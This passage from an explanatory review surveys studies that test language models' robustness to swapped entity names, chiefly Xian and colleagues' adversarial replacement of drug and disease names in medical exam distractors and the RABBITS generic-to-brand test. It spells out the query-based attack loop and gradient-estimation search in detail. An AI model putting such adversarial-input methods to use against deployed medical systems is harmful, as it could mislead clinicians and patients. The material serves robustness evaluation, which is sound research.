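Mondal compared BBAEG with TextFooler and with BAE, which uses BERT to suggest a replacement for each word, including the words inside names. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, BBAEG reduced accuracy the most, by 1 to 15 points more than TextFooler and 2 to 12 points more than BAE. In the other combination, an older model tested on the Twitter posts, TextFooler reduced accuracy the most. For BioBERT on the same posts, accuracy fell from 86% to 51% with TextFooler, 48% with BAE and 37% with BBAEG.

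How much of this gain came from the names is unclear. When Mondal tested the kinds of change separately, swapping in synonyms lowered accuracy by 35 points on average, and moving letters around lowered it by 38. The synonym figure also covers ordinary words, so the linked medical names account for only part of it. The quality of the altered text is stronger evidence for handling names as units. Experts classified 90% of BBAEG's sentences correctly on one collection and 94% on the other, compared with 78% and 85% for TextFooler's. BBAEG's changes therefore made about one sentence in ten or fewer misleading or unclear to a reader.

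A synonym can also be correct but very unusual. In one sentence, BBAEG replaced "schizophrenia" with "dementia praecox", a name for the disorder that psychiatrists abandoned long ago. A model trained on modern text will rarely have seen the old name, and a younger doctor might hesitate over it too.

### What each test held fixed

The experiments differ in what they changed, what they left alone and how hard they looked for damaging names.

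| Test | Kind of swap | What stayed fixed | Choice of new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirkson and colleagues | Different referent, one mention at a time | Rest of the sentence, type of the name | Any success among up to 50 random names |
| Lin and colleagues | Different referent, nearly all names | Other words, narrow class of most names | Random, from names that models failed on in isolation |
| Koleva and colleagues | Different referent, 20% to 100% of a column | Class of the column | Least similar name of the class |
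| Yan and colleagues | Consistent renaming of the answer | Rest of the passage and question | Random |
| Siro and Ajayi | Consistent renaming, six types | Other words | Random African name |
| Mondal | Same referent, plus changes to other words | Whether the sentence reports a harmful effect | Whichever changes the model's answer |

Only the two reading tests measure the effect of a typical new name. In the others, the researchers searched for damaging names or selected difficult ones beforehand, so their results are closer to a worst case. This explains some of the difference between a 99% success rate on BC5CDR and a loss of 2 or 3 points on SQuAD. The tasks also differ in context, since a SQuAD passage usually contains all the evidence for the answer, whereas a column of unknown names contains very little.

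In the tests of name recognition and tables, the model had to label the new name itself, and in Yan and colleagues' test the new name was the answer. A model that failed these tests may simply not have known the name. In Xian and colleagues' later tests on exam questions, a model could still succeed without knowing the new name.

### Newer models

Of these older results, the drop in performance from consistent renaming has the best support in newer models. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions for each. They made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing all the names, dates and numbers. Hand-written rules kept each version coherent, for example by preserving the order of events, and the program changed linked names together, such as a place and the word for its inhabitants.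 This avoids the kind of problem in the passage about the Aremu.

All nine models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed along with the names. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 7.0 points on these questions and 11.3 on the subset that required inference rather than arithmetic or working with dates. It lost only 3.3 points when the correct answer was the same in both versions of an article. The largest drop for any model on one kind of question was 15.7 points.

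Tighidet and colleagues found that the models rarely ignored the altered text and gave the real-world answer from memory, which would have been an obvious explanation. Longpre and colleagues had studied that failure in earlier models. Familiar names seem to help models reason about a text in some way beyond recalling the answer. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of names from that of numbers, because the fictitious versions changed both. Stronger models than these nine were also available by the time the paper appeared.

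*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) describes a test that changed only the names in 508 multiple-choice questions about insincere politeness in scenes between characters. The researchers renamed the characters throughout, kept their ranks, relationships and dialogue, and removed questions that depended on a name. The study's base model and three larger ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points on average. Qwen3.8-Max lost the most, so being larger did not prevent the drop here either. All the models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and they might do better with it on.

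Newer models are also sensitive to which name a text uses for an entity, as the models in Mondal's experiments were. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which researchers asked models for facts about the same entity under different names. Changes in spelling, such as capital letters or accents, affected the answers least, while alternative names and abbreviations affected them much more. Larger models in the same family tended to be more consistent, but even strong commercial models sometimes changed their answers.

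The success rates were highest for name recognition, but these are the least certain to apply today. They came from models with about 110 million parameters that had learned the task from a few thousand sentences, and nobody appears to have repeated the swaps on large language models. In the closest recent work, *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) told models to use arbitrary symbols in place of labels such as "person". They concluded that the models do more than repeat memorised pairs of names and labels. However, the names themselves were unchanged, so a model could pass that test and still miss an unfamiliar disease.

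Zhan and colleagues also give a reason for caution about medical text. After further training, language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters matched specialised name recognisers on general text. But on GENIA, a collection of molecular biology texts, the best language model scored 79.7, four points below the best specialised model, which was based on BERT. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of knowledge about the field.

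Recent work on tables, such as *The Power of Order* (2026), keeps every name and rearranges the rows and columns, which shouldn't affect the answer to a question about a table's contents. The results therefore can't show whether a current model would still recognize that a column lists athletes if it had never encountered their names.

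## Replacing wrong answer options with other drugs and diseases

Xian and colleagues put the new name in a wrong option. A model that can establish why the correct answer is right doesn't need to recognise that name, so a failure here is more surprising than a failure on a test of name recognition.

The researchers drew more than 9,300 questions from MedQA and more than 3,800 from MedMCQA. They counted a question as a drug question if at least one wrong option contained a name from the UMLS group "Chemicals & Drugs", and as a disease question if at least one contained a name from "Disorders". A question can be both.

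The replacement names came from the 2023 versions of two public databases. DrugCentral supplied over 2,300 names of medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database, which records links between chemicals, genes and diseases, supplied over 9,800 disease names. Both lists mix familiar names with obscure ones. For example, the disease list includes chromosome deletion syndromes that few doctors see.

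### How the attack works

The program deals with one question at a time:

1. It uses scispaCy to find the names in the four options.
2. It keeps only the names of the type under test, either drugs or diseases.
3. It separates the name in the key from the names in the distractors and looks up their embeddings.
4. It picks the distractor name closest to the key. This is the name it will replace.
5. It draws a new name from the list, leaving out the key.
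6. It puts the new name into the question and asks the model again.
7. If the model no longer chooses the key, the program records the new name and stops. Otherwise it crosses that name off the list and draws another, until it has used up the query budget.

Step 4 removes the distractor closest to the key, which is often the most tempting wrong option. If the replacement has little to do with the key, the question becomes easier for someone who knows medicine. Xian and colleagues write that they chose this rule for consistency and that it is not the specific cause of the effects they found.

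### How the program chooses a name

The drawing in step 5 is the new part of the method. The researchers call it powerscaled distance-weighted sampling. If h(k, e) is the cosine distance between the key k and a name e, the program draws the name e_j with probability

p_j = h(k, e_j)^n / Σ_i h(k, e_i)^n,

where the sum runs over all the names on the list. The tester sets the exponent n. A negative n favours names close to the key, a positive n favours distant ones, and n = 0 gives every name the same chance.

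Suppose the list has only three names, at distances 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from the key. With n = −5, their weights are 0.1^−5 = 100,000, 0.3^−5 ≈ 412 and 0.6^−5 ≈ 13. Dividing each weight by the total gives the first row of this table.

| n | Name at distance 0.1 | Name at distance 0.3 | Name at distance 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
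| 5 | 0.01% | 3.0% | 97.0% |

With thousands of names, the same exponent has a weaker effect because distant names outnumber close ones. If one disease lay at distance 0.1 and the other 9,799 at 0.6, the close one would have a 44% chance of being picked at n = −5 and a more than 99.9% chance at n = −10. This helps explain why the best exponents were often large in magnitude. The researchers tried values from −50 to 50 in steps of 5 or 10, and most of those they chose were between 5 and 30 or between −30 and −5.

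They kept the value with the highest success rate on each side of zero. The query budget doesn't include the queries used for this tuning, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning. Picking the best of several noisy results also makes the chosen value look slightly better than it is. If a test covered 1,500 questions with a true success rate of 12%, chance would typically move the measured rate by about 0.8 percentage points, and the best of five settings could come out about a point too high. An advantage of one point over random names is therefore weak evidence, though many of the reported advantages are larger.

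The distances depend on the embedding model. For the main results, the researchers used CODER, a model trained to tell UMLS concepts apart. They also tried GTE-base, a model trained on general web text.

### Searching by estimated gradients

Xian and colleagues compared their sampling method with DiscreteZOO, which Berger and colleagues introduced in 2021 for synonym attacks on models the size of BERT. The sampling method uses the model's answers only to know when to stop, while DiscreteZOO uses them to choose which name to try next.

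A gradient is the direction in which a quantity changes fastest. Someone with access to a model's internal numbers can calculate it exactly. DiscreteZOO estimates it from outside, by trying M nearby names and measuring how the model's output changes. If **e**₀ is the embedding of the old name, **e**_i that of a test name and f the model's output, the estimate is

**g** = (1/M) Σ_i [f(e_i) − f(e₀)] (**e**_i − **e**₀) / ‖**e**_i − **e**₀‖².

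The program then moves from **e**₀ to **e**₀ − λ**g**, where λ sets the size of the step. A name rarely falls at exactly that point, so the program picks the closest one.

In a made-up example with a two-dimensional embedding, the old name is at (0, 0) and f is the model's confidence in the correct answer. A test name at (1, 0) lowers the confidence by 0.2, and one at (0, 1) has no effect. The estimate is half of −0.2 × (1, 0), or (−0.1, 0). With λ = 20, the program moves to (2, 0), further in the direction that lowered the confidence.

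Each test name requires one query, and the attack needs at least three queries in total, so it doesn't appear in the one-query results. In a trial on MedAlpaca-7B, a medical model, using only two test names per estimate made the success rate level off early. Using more test names led to a higher final rate but could slow the rise at the start.

The search is also harder when the program receives only the option the model chose. If f records just whether the answer is right, every difference in the formula is zero until a test name changes the answer, and by then the program has already found an adversarial name. Xian and colleagues define f as the model's text output but don't explain how they turn it into a number, so it's hard to know how much these differences guided the search. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* applies a related search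 to medical models that read images. In that attack, the tester can see the scores for possible next tokens, which can shift slightly even when the answer stays the same.

### Success rates with one query and with eight

The researchers tested general models from Google (the Flan series) and OpenAI (GPT-3.5) and four models adapted to medicine. The models answered without seeing examples or explaining their answers, which partly explains why their accuracy was lower than their developers report.

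This table gives the results with one query per question. Each group of three success rates covers random names, names drawn close to the key and names drawn far from it, in that order.

| Model | Names swapped | MedQA accuracy before | MedQA success: random / near / far | MedMCQA accuracy before | MedMCQA success: random / near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl (3B) | Drugs | 31.8% | 10.4 / 13.5 / 10.7 | 26.5% | 14.3 / 19.6 / 15.1 |
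| | Diseases | 33.5% | 11.0 / 16.1 / 12.5 | 26.1% | 23.8 / 25.7 / 31.8 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (11B) | Drugs | 32.3% | 9.6 / 13.6 / 11.2 | 29.1% | 12.7 / 19.6 / 16.2 |
| | Diseases | 34.5% | 12.2 / 20.0 / 12.8 | 37.6% | 15.2 / 26.6 / 23.9 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | Drugs | 38.2% | 8.6 / 12.3 / 10.5 | 41.6% | 13.9 / 15.1 / 12.7 |
| | Diseases | 39.6% | 10.1 / 15.7 / 13.1 | 40.8% | 15.7 / 25.5 / 17.7 |
| MedAlpaca-7B | Drugs | 47.9% | 7.2 / 8.2 / 9.6 | 44.8% | 13.9 / 16.2 / 15.9 |
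| | Diseases | 49.8% | 8.4 / 12.5 / 9.2 | 43.4% | 14.8 / 19.1 / 13.7 |
| LM2-Medtuned-13B | Drugs | 37.1% | 16.4 / 18.1 / 17.8 | 56.8% | 15.3 / 17.3 / 18.1 |
| | Diseases | 39.8% | 19.6 / 23.1 / 19.6 | 51.5% | 19.0 / 27.6 / 21.0 |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | Drugs | 38.2% | 12.6 / 13.3 / 13.5 | 61.4% | 10.2 / 13.8 / 12.7 |
| | Diseases | 44.1% | 16.9 / 21.5 / 18.7 | 62.4% | 15.4 / 20.1 / 11.9 |

To save computing time, the researchers tested two more models on only one dataset each. Before any swap, GPT-3.5 answered 43.8% of the drug questions and 45.3% of the disease questions correctly, and the highest success rates against it were 11.2% and 11.5%. JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2 was far more accurate, at 82.7% on drugs and 77.1% on diseases. Swapping in random, near and far drug names succeeded against it in 10.4%, 10.2% and 11.8% of cases, so choosing drug names by distance hardly helped. For diseases, the rates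 were 9.5%, 18.5% and 11.3%.

At their best rates, disease swaps did more damage than drug swaps for every model on every dataset. The longer disease list probably offers more names close to any given key. That can't be the whole reason, because random disease names also did more damage than random drug names in 12 of the 14 comparisons.

Success rates were mostly higher on MedMCQA, whose short questions often offer little to compare except names. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues) used an automatic classifier to sort the questions of 11 biomedical tests, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and found that only 32.8% needed multi-step reasoning. When a question only requires recalling a fact about a name, a model that is unsure of the fact gets less help from the rest of the question.

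The researchers tested four of the models with eight queries per question. The columns for sampling and gradient search show the better of two settings: near or far names for sampling, and CODER or GTE-base for gradient search.

| Model | Names swapped | MedQA: random | MedQA: sampling | MedQA: gradient | MedMCQA: random | MedMCQA: sampling | MedMCQA: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl | Drugs | 22.0% | 29.3% | 21.7% | 32.5% | 48.3% | 34.3% |
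| | Diseases | 27.2% | 38.8% | 23.2% | 47.1% | 61.7% | 45.8% |
| Flan-UL2 | Drugs | 22.5% | 27.5% | 20.4% | 26.4% | 35.6% | 30.7% |
| | Diseases | 25.8% | 34.9% | 25.7% | 39.2% | 49.5% | 41.3% |
| MedAlpaca-7B | Drugs | 16.8% | 22.3% | 22.8% | 27.9% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| | Diseases | 21.7% | 30.3% | 26.5% | 29.8% | 43.9% | 40.5% |
| Palmyra-Med-20B | Drugs | 30.1% | 31.4% | 29.6% | 28.5% | 37.3% | 35.4% |
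| | Diseases | 33.2% | 35.1% | 34.5% | 41.1% | 48.4% | 50.1% |

Gradient search had the highest rate in three of the 16 comparisons: drug swaps against MedAlpaca-7B on both datasets and disease swaps against Palmyra-Med-20B on MedMCQA. In six others, it did worse than drawing names at random. With so few queries, using some to estimate a direction often hurt more than it helped.

The researchers also increased the budget to nearly 100 queries in two cases. Success rates rose quickly at first and then levelled off. Sampling kept a clear lead over gradient search against Flan-T5-xl when both used CODER, but the lead shrank with GTE-base, and gradient search moved ahead against MedAlpaca-7B, so the advantage of sampling depends on the model and the embedding. Trying the nearest names in order, without random drawing, worked almost as well as the sampling formula.

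### How many of the lost answers were guesses

Several of these models did only slightly better than the 25% that random guessing would give. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share κ of the questions and guesses the rest with equal chances. Its accuracy is then

a = κ + (1 − κ)/4, so κ = (4a − 1)/3.

Flan-T5-xl answered 26.1% of the MedMCQA disease questions correctly, which gives κ ≈ 1.5%. By this estimate, about 94% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. The highest success rate in the eight-query tests, 61.7%, comes from these same questions, so it hardly measures lost medical knowledge.

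The model wasn't picking a new option at random after each edit, though. Random guessing would lose a correct answer 75% of the time with one query, and the chance of staying correct through eight would be (1/4)^8, or about 0.0015%. The observed rates of losing a correct answer never exceeded 31.8% with one query or 61.7% with eight.

That comparison rules out only one kind of guessing. Because the models always gave their most probable answer, a model without the relevant knowledge may have guessed consistently. A model that always chose option A would be right about a quarter of the time, and its attack success rate would be zero because its answer would never change. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a model has the relevant knowledge.

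The increase from one query to eight also shows that some answers were much easier to change than others. Random disease names changed 23.8% of Flan-T5-xl's correct MedMCQA answers with one query. If every question had the same chance of failing on each attempt, eight attempts would change 1 − (1 − 0.238)^8, or about 89%, but they changed only 47.1%. Many answers stayed the same through all eight attempts, perhaps because the model had learned the relevant facts or because it chose answers by a fixed pattern.

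JSL-MedLM3-8Bv2 provides better evidence, because guessing explains much less of its score. Its accuracy on the disease questions is 77.1%, so by the same calculation about 10% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Even if every lucky answer had failed, those failures would account for only 10 points of the 18.5% success rate. For drugs, they would account for 7 points of the 11.8%.

But real test-takers often eliminate some options before they guess. If the model narrowed every question it didn't know down to two options, about 30% of its correct disease answers would be lucky guesses. Guessing again after the swap, it would get half of those wrong, for an attack success rate of about 15%. For drugs, the rate would be about 10%. Partial knowledge of this kind could explain most of the damage to even the most accurate model in the study, without the model losing any facts it firmly knew.

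That model's high accuracy may also be misleading, because a medical model may have seen many of the questions, with their answers, before the test. Developers usually train on about four fifths of MedQA's 12,723 English questions and hold back the rest for testing. Xian and colleagues used over 9,300 of them, so most must come from the part meant for training.

### Close names and obscure names

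The success rate often had one peak at a negative n and another at a positive n. Xian and colleagues call this the two-regime effect and suggest that names close to the key and names far from it fool models for different reasons.

A name close to the correct answer may be hard to tell apart from it, as "diabetes" is from "diabetes II". Confusion between things of the same type is common outside medicine too. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026) reports that in 29.9% of a question-answering model's errors, the model chose the wrong entity of the right type, such as 2017 instead of 2019 when both years appeared in the text. That error occurred without anyone searching for a damaging name.

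Distant names may work because they are obscure. The distant drugs that appeared most often in successful attacks included N-acetylglucosamine and technetium Tc 99m exametazime, a radioactive substance used in medical scans. The diseases were often chromosome deletion syndromes or other rare disorders. The same names recurred across questions and models, so the researchers describe them as reusable.

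They measured this repetition with the Gini-Simpson index. If q_j is the share of successful attacks that used name j, the index is

1 − Σ_j q_j²,

which is the chance that two successes picked at random used different names. With 100 equally common names it is 0.99. If one name accounts for 70% of the successes and 30 others for 1% each, it drops to about 0.51. In the experiments, the index was high for close names and fell sharply as n became large and positive.

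Part of this drop follows from the sampling formula. Close names differ from key to key (asthma and malaria have different neighbours), but the most distant names are often the same few outliers, so a large positive n makes the program draw them repeatedly. If it drew N-acetylglucosamine in 60% of attacks and every drug were equally damaging, that drug would still appear in 60% of the successes. Xian and colleagues rank names only by their number of successes, but showing that a name is unusually damaging would require dividing its successes by the number of times the program tried it.

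Judging by the success rates, distant names as a group were barely more damaging than random ones. With one query, their average advantage was only 1.7 points, even after tuning. With eight queries, it was about 0.3 points, and distant names did worse than random ones in six of the 16 comparisons. Names such as N-acetylglucosamine may still have a special effect.

A name can also be far from the key in the embedding without being obscure. Aspirin may be far from a key such as "schizophrenia", yet its name appears many times in any medical model's training data. Comparing common and rare names at the same distance would separate the two explanations, but the study does not include this comparison.

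The evidence for close names is much stronger. With one query, close names did better than random names in 27 of the 28 comparisons, by an average of 6 points for diseases and just under 3 for drugs. With eight queries, they did better in all 16, by almost 9 points on average. However, close names are also the most likely to be correct answers.

### Whether the new option is also right

As with Tylenol and acetaminophen, removing the key from the list of candidates does not remove broader or narrower names for it. For example, a question might describe a patient whose heart tracing points to damage in the lower wall of the heart, with "myocardial infarction" (a heart attack) as the key. If the program replaced a distractor with "inferior wall myocardial infarction", the new option would be more precise than the key, and a model that chose it should be marked correct. A formula that favours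 close names more strongly will draw names like this one more often.

Neither the main text nor the appendices describe doctors checking whether the altered questions still had one best answer. The similarity scores for whole prompts can't show whether they did. The average score was lowest for randomly drawn names and higher for both close and distant names, so it doesn't even track how far the new name is from the correct answer.

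Their eight printed examples of full questions give some idea of how large the problem might be:

| Subject of the question | Swap | Problem with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Headache while taking phenelzine | Creatine phosphokinase to parathyroid hormone | The new option is arguably right too |
| Chest pain on exertion | Metoprolol to N-acetylglucosamine | None |
| Collapse while playing football | Viral infection to Muller Barth Menger syndrome | None |
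| Signs of an overactive thyroid | Fine tremor to nonpuerperal galactorrhea | The new option is arguably right too |
| Opioid overdose | Naltrexone to tienilic acid | The model was wrong before the swap |
| Suspected osteomalacia | Dietary vitamin D2 to stiripentol | None |
| Treatment of Dravet syndrome | Icatibant to tocilizumab | The model was wrong before the swap |
| Drug that may serve as a sedative | Zolpidem to N-acetylglucosamine | The swap removed the right answer |

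In the thyroid question, a woman has a lump in her neck, and her nephew suspects a condition caused by mutations in the receptor for thyroid-stimulating hormone. The task is to pick the additional finding that would most suggest a different cause. The correct answer is nonpitting edema, a firm swelling that points to Graves' disease, an autoimmune disorder. The new option is nonpuerperal galactorrhea, the production of breast milk without a recent birth. It can be a sign of a pituitary tumour, and some pituitary tumours also overstimulate the thyroid. Graves' disease is much more common, so nonpitting edema is still the better answer, but a doctor could defend galactorrhea.

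The right answer to the Dravet question is stiripentol, an epilepsy drug. The model chose tafamidis before the swap and tocilizumab after it, both of which are wrong.

Only three of the eight examples clearly show a right answer turning into a wrong one. This doesn't mean that five-eighths of all the successes were invalid, because the examples aren't a random sample and Xian and colleagues printed most of them to illustrate how explanations change. But if researchers can choose examples like these without noticing the problems, an automatic count over thousands of questions will include many more invalid successes. A panel of doctors could estimate their share by judging a few hundred randomly chosen successes, with close and distant names kept separate.

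### Model size

Xian and colleagues conclude that robustness increased with model size among general models but decreased among medical ones. Their figures only partly support this. Attacks generally succeeded less often against Flan-UL2, with 20 billion parameters, than against the smaller Flan models. But Flan-T5-xxl, with 11 billion, was no more robust than Flan-T5-xl, with 3 billion, in three of the four one-query comparisons. On the MedQA disease questions, the best attack succeeded 20.0% of the time against Flan-T5-xxl and 16.1% against Flan-T5-xl.

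The researchers point out that, of the medical models, Palmyra-Med-20B was more sensitive than MedAlpaca-7B despite being almost three times as large. On MedQA, the highest rates for disease names were 21.5% for Palmyra-Med-20B and 12.5% for MedAlpaca-7B. The difference nearly disappears on MedMCQA, where the rates were 20.1% and 19.1%, and Palmyra-Med-20B was the more robust of the two for drug names.

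These medical models also come from different developers, who used different base models and training texts. Palmyra-Med-20B ran with its internal numbers rounded to four bits for speed, which may have affected its answers. Any of these differences could matter more than size. A better test would compare several sizes of model from one medical family, all trained on the same data.

### Explanations that follow the wrong answer

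The researchers also examined whether a common method of explaining a model's answer would reveal that something had gone wrong. They used Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the tokens of the question, and the payoff is the model's score for an answer. A token's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that token is added, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added.

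Suppose a question has two words, A and B, and the model's probability for an answer is 0.25 with neither word, 0.45 with A alone, 0.35 with B alone and 0.85 with both. A adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.35. B adds 0.10 or 0.40, so its value is 0.25. The two values add up to the total increase of 0.60. A long exam question has too many orders to try, so Xian and colleagues used an approximation that handles neighbouring tokens in groups.

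They calculated the values for two Flan-T5 models before and after successful swaps. The token with the highest value usually matched the model's chosen answer both times. The values changed most near the new name, although the patient's description, the stem and the key stayed the same. Someone who looked at the highlighted words would see apparent support for the wrong option, just as they had for the right one before the swap.

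Xian and colleagues call these explanations deceptive, which is fair as a warning to doctors who might take a tidy explanation as a sign that the answer is right. But Shapley values describe what influenced the model's output, not whether the output is correct. If a swap changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation should change too. An explanation that still pointed to the right answer would be more misleading, because it would hide the swap's effect.

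### What the results mean for newer models

Xian and colleagues published the study in 2024 and tested models released between 2022 and 2024. The prompt told the models to answer without explanation. Reasoning through the case first might help a model rule out N-acetylglucosamine, which has nothing to do with chest pain, or it might lead the model to a plausible wrong option. The study can't show which is more likely.

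Guessing should be less of a problem with more accurate models. At 95% accuracy, by the calculation above, fewer than 2% of the correct answers would be lucky guesses, so a success rate of 10% would be hard to attribute to blind guessing. Replacements that are also correct would become a more serious problem, because a model with more medical knowledge is better able to recognize when a new option is as good as the original answer.

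Repeating the experiment would not be expensive. The researchers have released their code and data, and a one-query test on their MedMCQA questions needs fewer than 8,000 queries, including one for each original question. The main expenses would be having doctors review the altered questions and adding a control, such as shuffling the options, which can also change a model's answer.

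## Replacing a generic drug name with its brand name

When Xian and colleagues put a different drug into a wrong option, the new option was sometimes also correct. Replacing a drug's generic name with a brand name mostly avoids this problem, because both names refer to the same drug. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a test, RABBITS (Robust Assessment of Biomedical Benchmarks Involving drug Term Substitutions).

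An official body assigns a drug's generic name in the United States, according to Smith Marsh (2023) in *Overview of Generic Drugs and Drug Naming*. The company that sells the drug chooses the brand name, and one generic drug can have many brands. Doctors use both kinds of name. *Examining patterns in medication documentation of trade and generic names* covers 9,763 patient charts from one academic family practice in 2014. For a chosen set of drugs, 45% of the charts contained only brand names and 32% only generic names. Usage varied greatly by drug. Doctors wrote the generic name in over 99% of the charts that mentioned metformin, a diabetes drug, but in only 7% of those that mentioned sildenafil, which is sold under brands such as Viagra.

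### From 2,271 generic names to 525 pairs

Gallifant and colleagues built their list of names in several rounds:

1. **Extract the names.** They took 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names from RxNorm, using its links between ingredients and brands.
2. **Remove everyday words.** Some brand names, such as "today" and "perform", also occur in text that has nothing to do with drugs. After two of the researchers removed names like these, 581 generic names and 4,297 brands remained. This is a surprisingly large cut if it removed only names with everyday meanings.
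3. **Try the swap.** A program found and replaced the names in exam questions, and two physicians on the team recorded what went wrong.
4. **Filter the brands.** The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each brand's main component was the paired generic drug and whether people, rather than animals, were its main users. This removed 1,247 brands.
5. **Choose one brand per drug.** A second language model, from the company Cohere, listed brands for each generic name. A physician picked one for each, which gave 525 pairs.
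6. **Swap again.** The program repeated the replacements with these pairs, and the two physicians removed any question that was still ambiguous or inconsistent.

The physicians' notes from the trial swap show how often a correct-looking entry in a drug database produces a bad question. The most common errors were:

- **Combination brands.** The program replaced the brand name of a medicine with several ingredients by the name of just one of them.
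- **Half-replaced combinations.** "Trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole", an antibiotic with two ingredients, became "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", a mixture of brand and generic names.
- **Veterinary brands.** Some of the brands were for animals.
- **Wrong formulations.** The name of a cream or ointment replaced a drug that the patient was receiving into a vein.
- **Substances in the body.** Insulin, thyroxine, calcium and vitamin A are all drugs in RxNorm, but a question may be about the body's own supply. A healthy pancreas releases insulin, not Humulin.
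- **Substances in food.** Caffeine and tryptophan have the same problem.

Type-consistent substitution wouldn't catch any of these errors, since every replacement is still a drug.

The filtering step may have made the test slightly easier for GPT-4o than for other models. If GPT-4o didn't recognise an obscure brand, it may have answered that the brand and generic names did not match, and the researchers would then have removed a valid pair. A larger share of the remaining pairs would then involve brands that GPT-4o knew.

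The researchers considered five sets of questions and kept two, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two of the others contained fewer than 100 drug names, and the third overlapped with MedQA. The final test has 378 of MedQA's 1,271 test questions and 348 of MedMCQA's 4,180. It includes 816 generic-to-brand replacements in MedQA and 626 in MedMCQA, or roughly two per question. The exams almost always use generic names, so only 5 brand names in MedQA and 24 in MedMCQA could be replaced with generic ones. The reported results therefore cover only the change from generic to brand.

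The program replaced names in both the questions and the answer options. After the swap, the MedMCQA question about which drug may be used as a sedative would offer Zomig, Zyflo, Ambien and Hivid instead of zolmitriptan, zileuton, zolpidem and zalcitabine. Many people would find that version easier because Ambien is a well-known sleeping pill. Other questions would become harder, especially for a student who learned only generic names. RABBITS has no scores from doctors or students, so it's unclear how much the swap would lower a person's accuracy.

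### What happened to the scores

Gallifant and colleagues tested 23 models on both versions of each question, without worked examples. Each drug had one fixed brand name, so the results reflect ordinary swaps rather than a search for names that cause errors. RABBITS also compares total accuracy, which, unlike an attack success rate, includes questions that a model answered correctly only after the swap.

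This table shows the percentage of correct answers with generic names and then with brand names. The last column is the average change over the two sets, in percentage points.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 58.5 → 53.4 | 72.4 → 60.3 | −8.5 |
| Command R+ | 60.3 → 56.6 | 61.5 → 49.1 | −8.0 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 → 59.8 | 69.3 → 59.8 | −7.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 66.7 | −6.9 |
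| Qwen2-7B | 59.0 → 53.7 | 63.5 → 55.2 | −6.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.2 → 48.7 | 56.9 → 48.3 | −6.6 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 71.4 → 67.5 | 70.4 → 61.8 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.8 → 55.0 | 59.2 → 52.9 | −6.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 62.4 → 60.1 | 64.9 → 55.5 | −5.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 79.9 | −4.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.0 → 52.6 | 52.3 → 46.0 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.4 → 74.1 | 77.9 → 71.6 | −3.8 |
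| Aya-23-35B | 51.1 → 47.9 | 52.9 → 48.6 | −3.7 |
| Phi-2 | 43.9 → 41.8 | 42.2 → 37.6 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 88.4 | 90.5 → 86.5 | −2.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.6 → 87.3 | 86.5 → 82.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 92.3 → 89.9 | 91.7 → 88.8 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 97.1 → 96.0 | 97.4 → 94.8 | −1.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37.3 → 34.4 | 34.2 → 33.9 | −1.6 |
| Phi-1 | 20.9 → 21.7 | 25.9 → 24.1 | −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3 → 96.0 | 98.3 → 97.7 | −0.4 |
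| Phi-1.5 | 34.7 → 34.9 | 30.5 → 31.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 70.6 → 73.0 | 68.1 → 73.9 | +4.1 |

With brand names, the models' accuracy fell by 3.9 points on average, and 21 of the 23 did worse. The average drop was 5.4 points on MedMCQA and 2.4 on MedQA. For Llama-3-70B, average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 69.7%, and most of that drop came from MedMCQA.

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to the swap, but their figures don't show a clear trend. The largest Llama 3 model lost slightly more than the small one, while Qwen2-72B lost much less than Qwen2-7B. The three Mistral models, which range from 7 to 176 billion parameters, all lost about 6 points. The smallest Phi models lost almost nothing, but their scores were already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they had little room to fall.

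The drop was larger for three versions of Llama 3 that developers had trained further on medical material than for the original models. These three were the highest-ranked models on a public ranking of medical models that the researchers could access at the time. Two medical versions of the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 80% to 66% and from 85% to 70%, while the original fell from 60% to 53%. The difference was smaller at 70 billion parameters, where the medical version lost 9 points and the original lost 7.

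Gallifant and colleagues suggest that such drops could help identify models that are overfitted to the exams. But the medically trained models kept much of their advantage after the swap. The first 8-billion-parameter version scored 20 points above the original model with generic names and 13 points above it with brand names. The second version kept 17 points of a 25-point advantage. Training on exam questions that nearly always use generic names could produce this pattern even if the training data contained none of the test questions.

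### Knowing which brand is which

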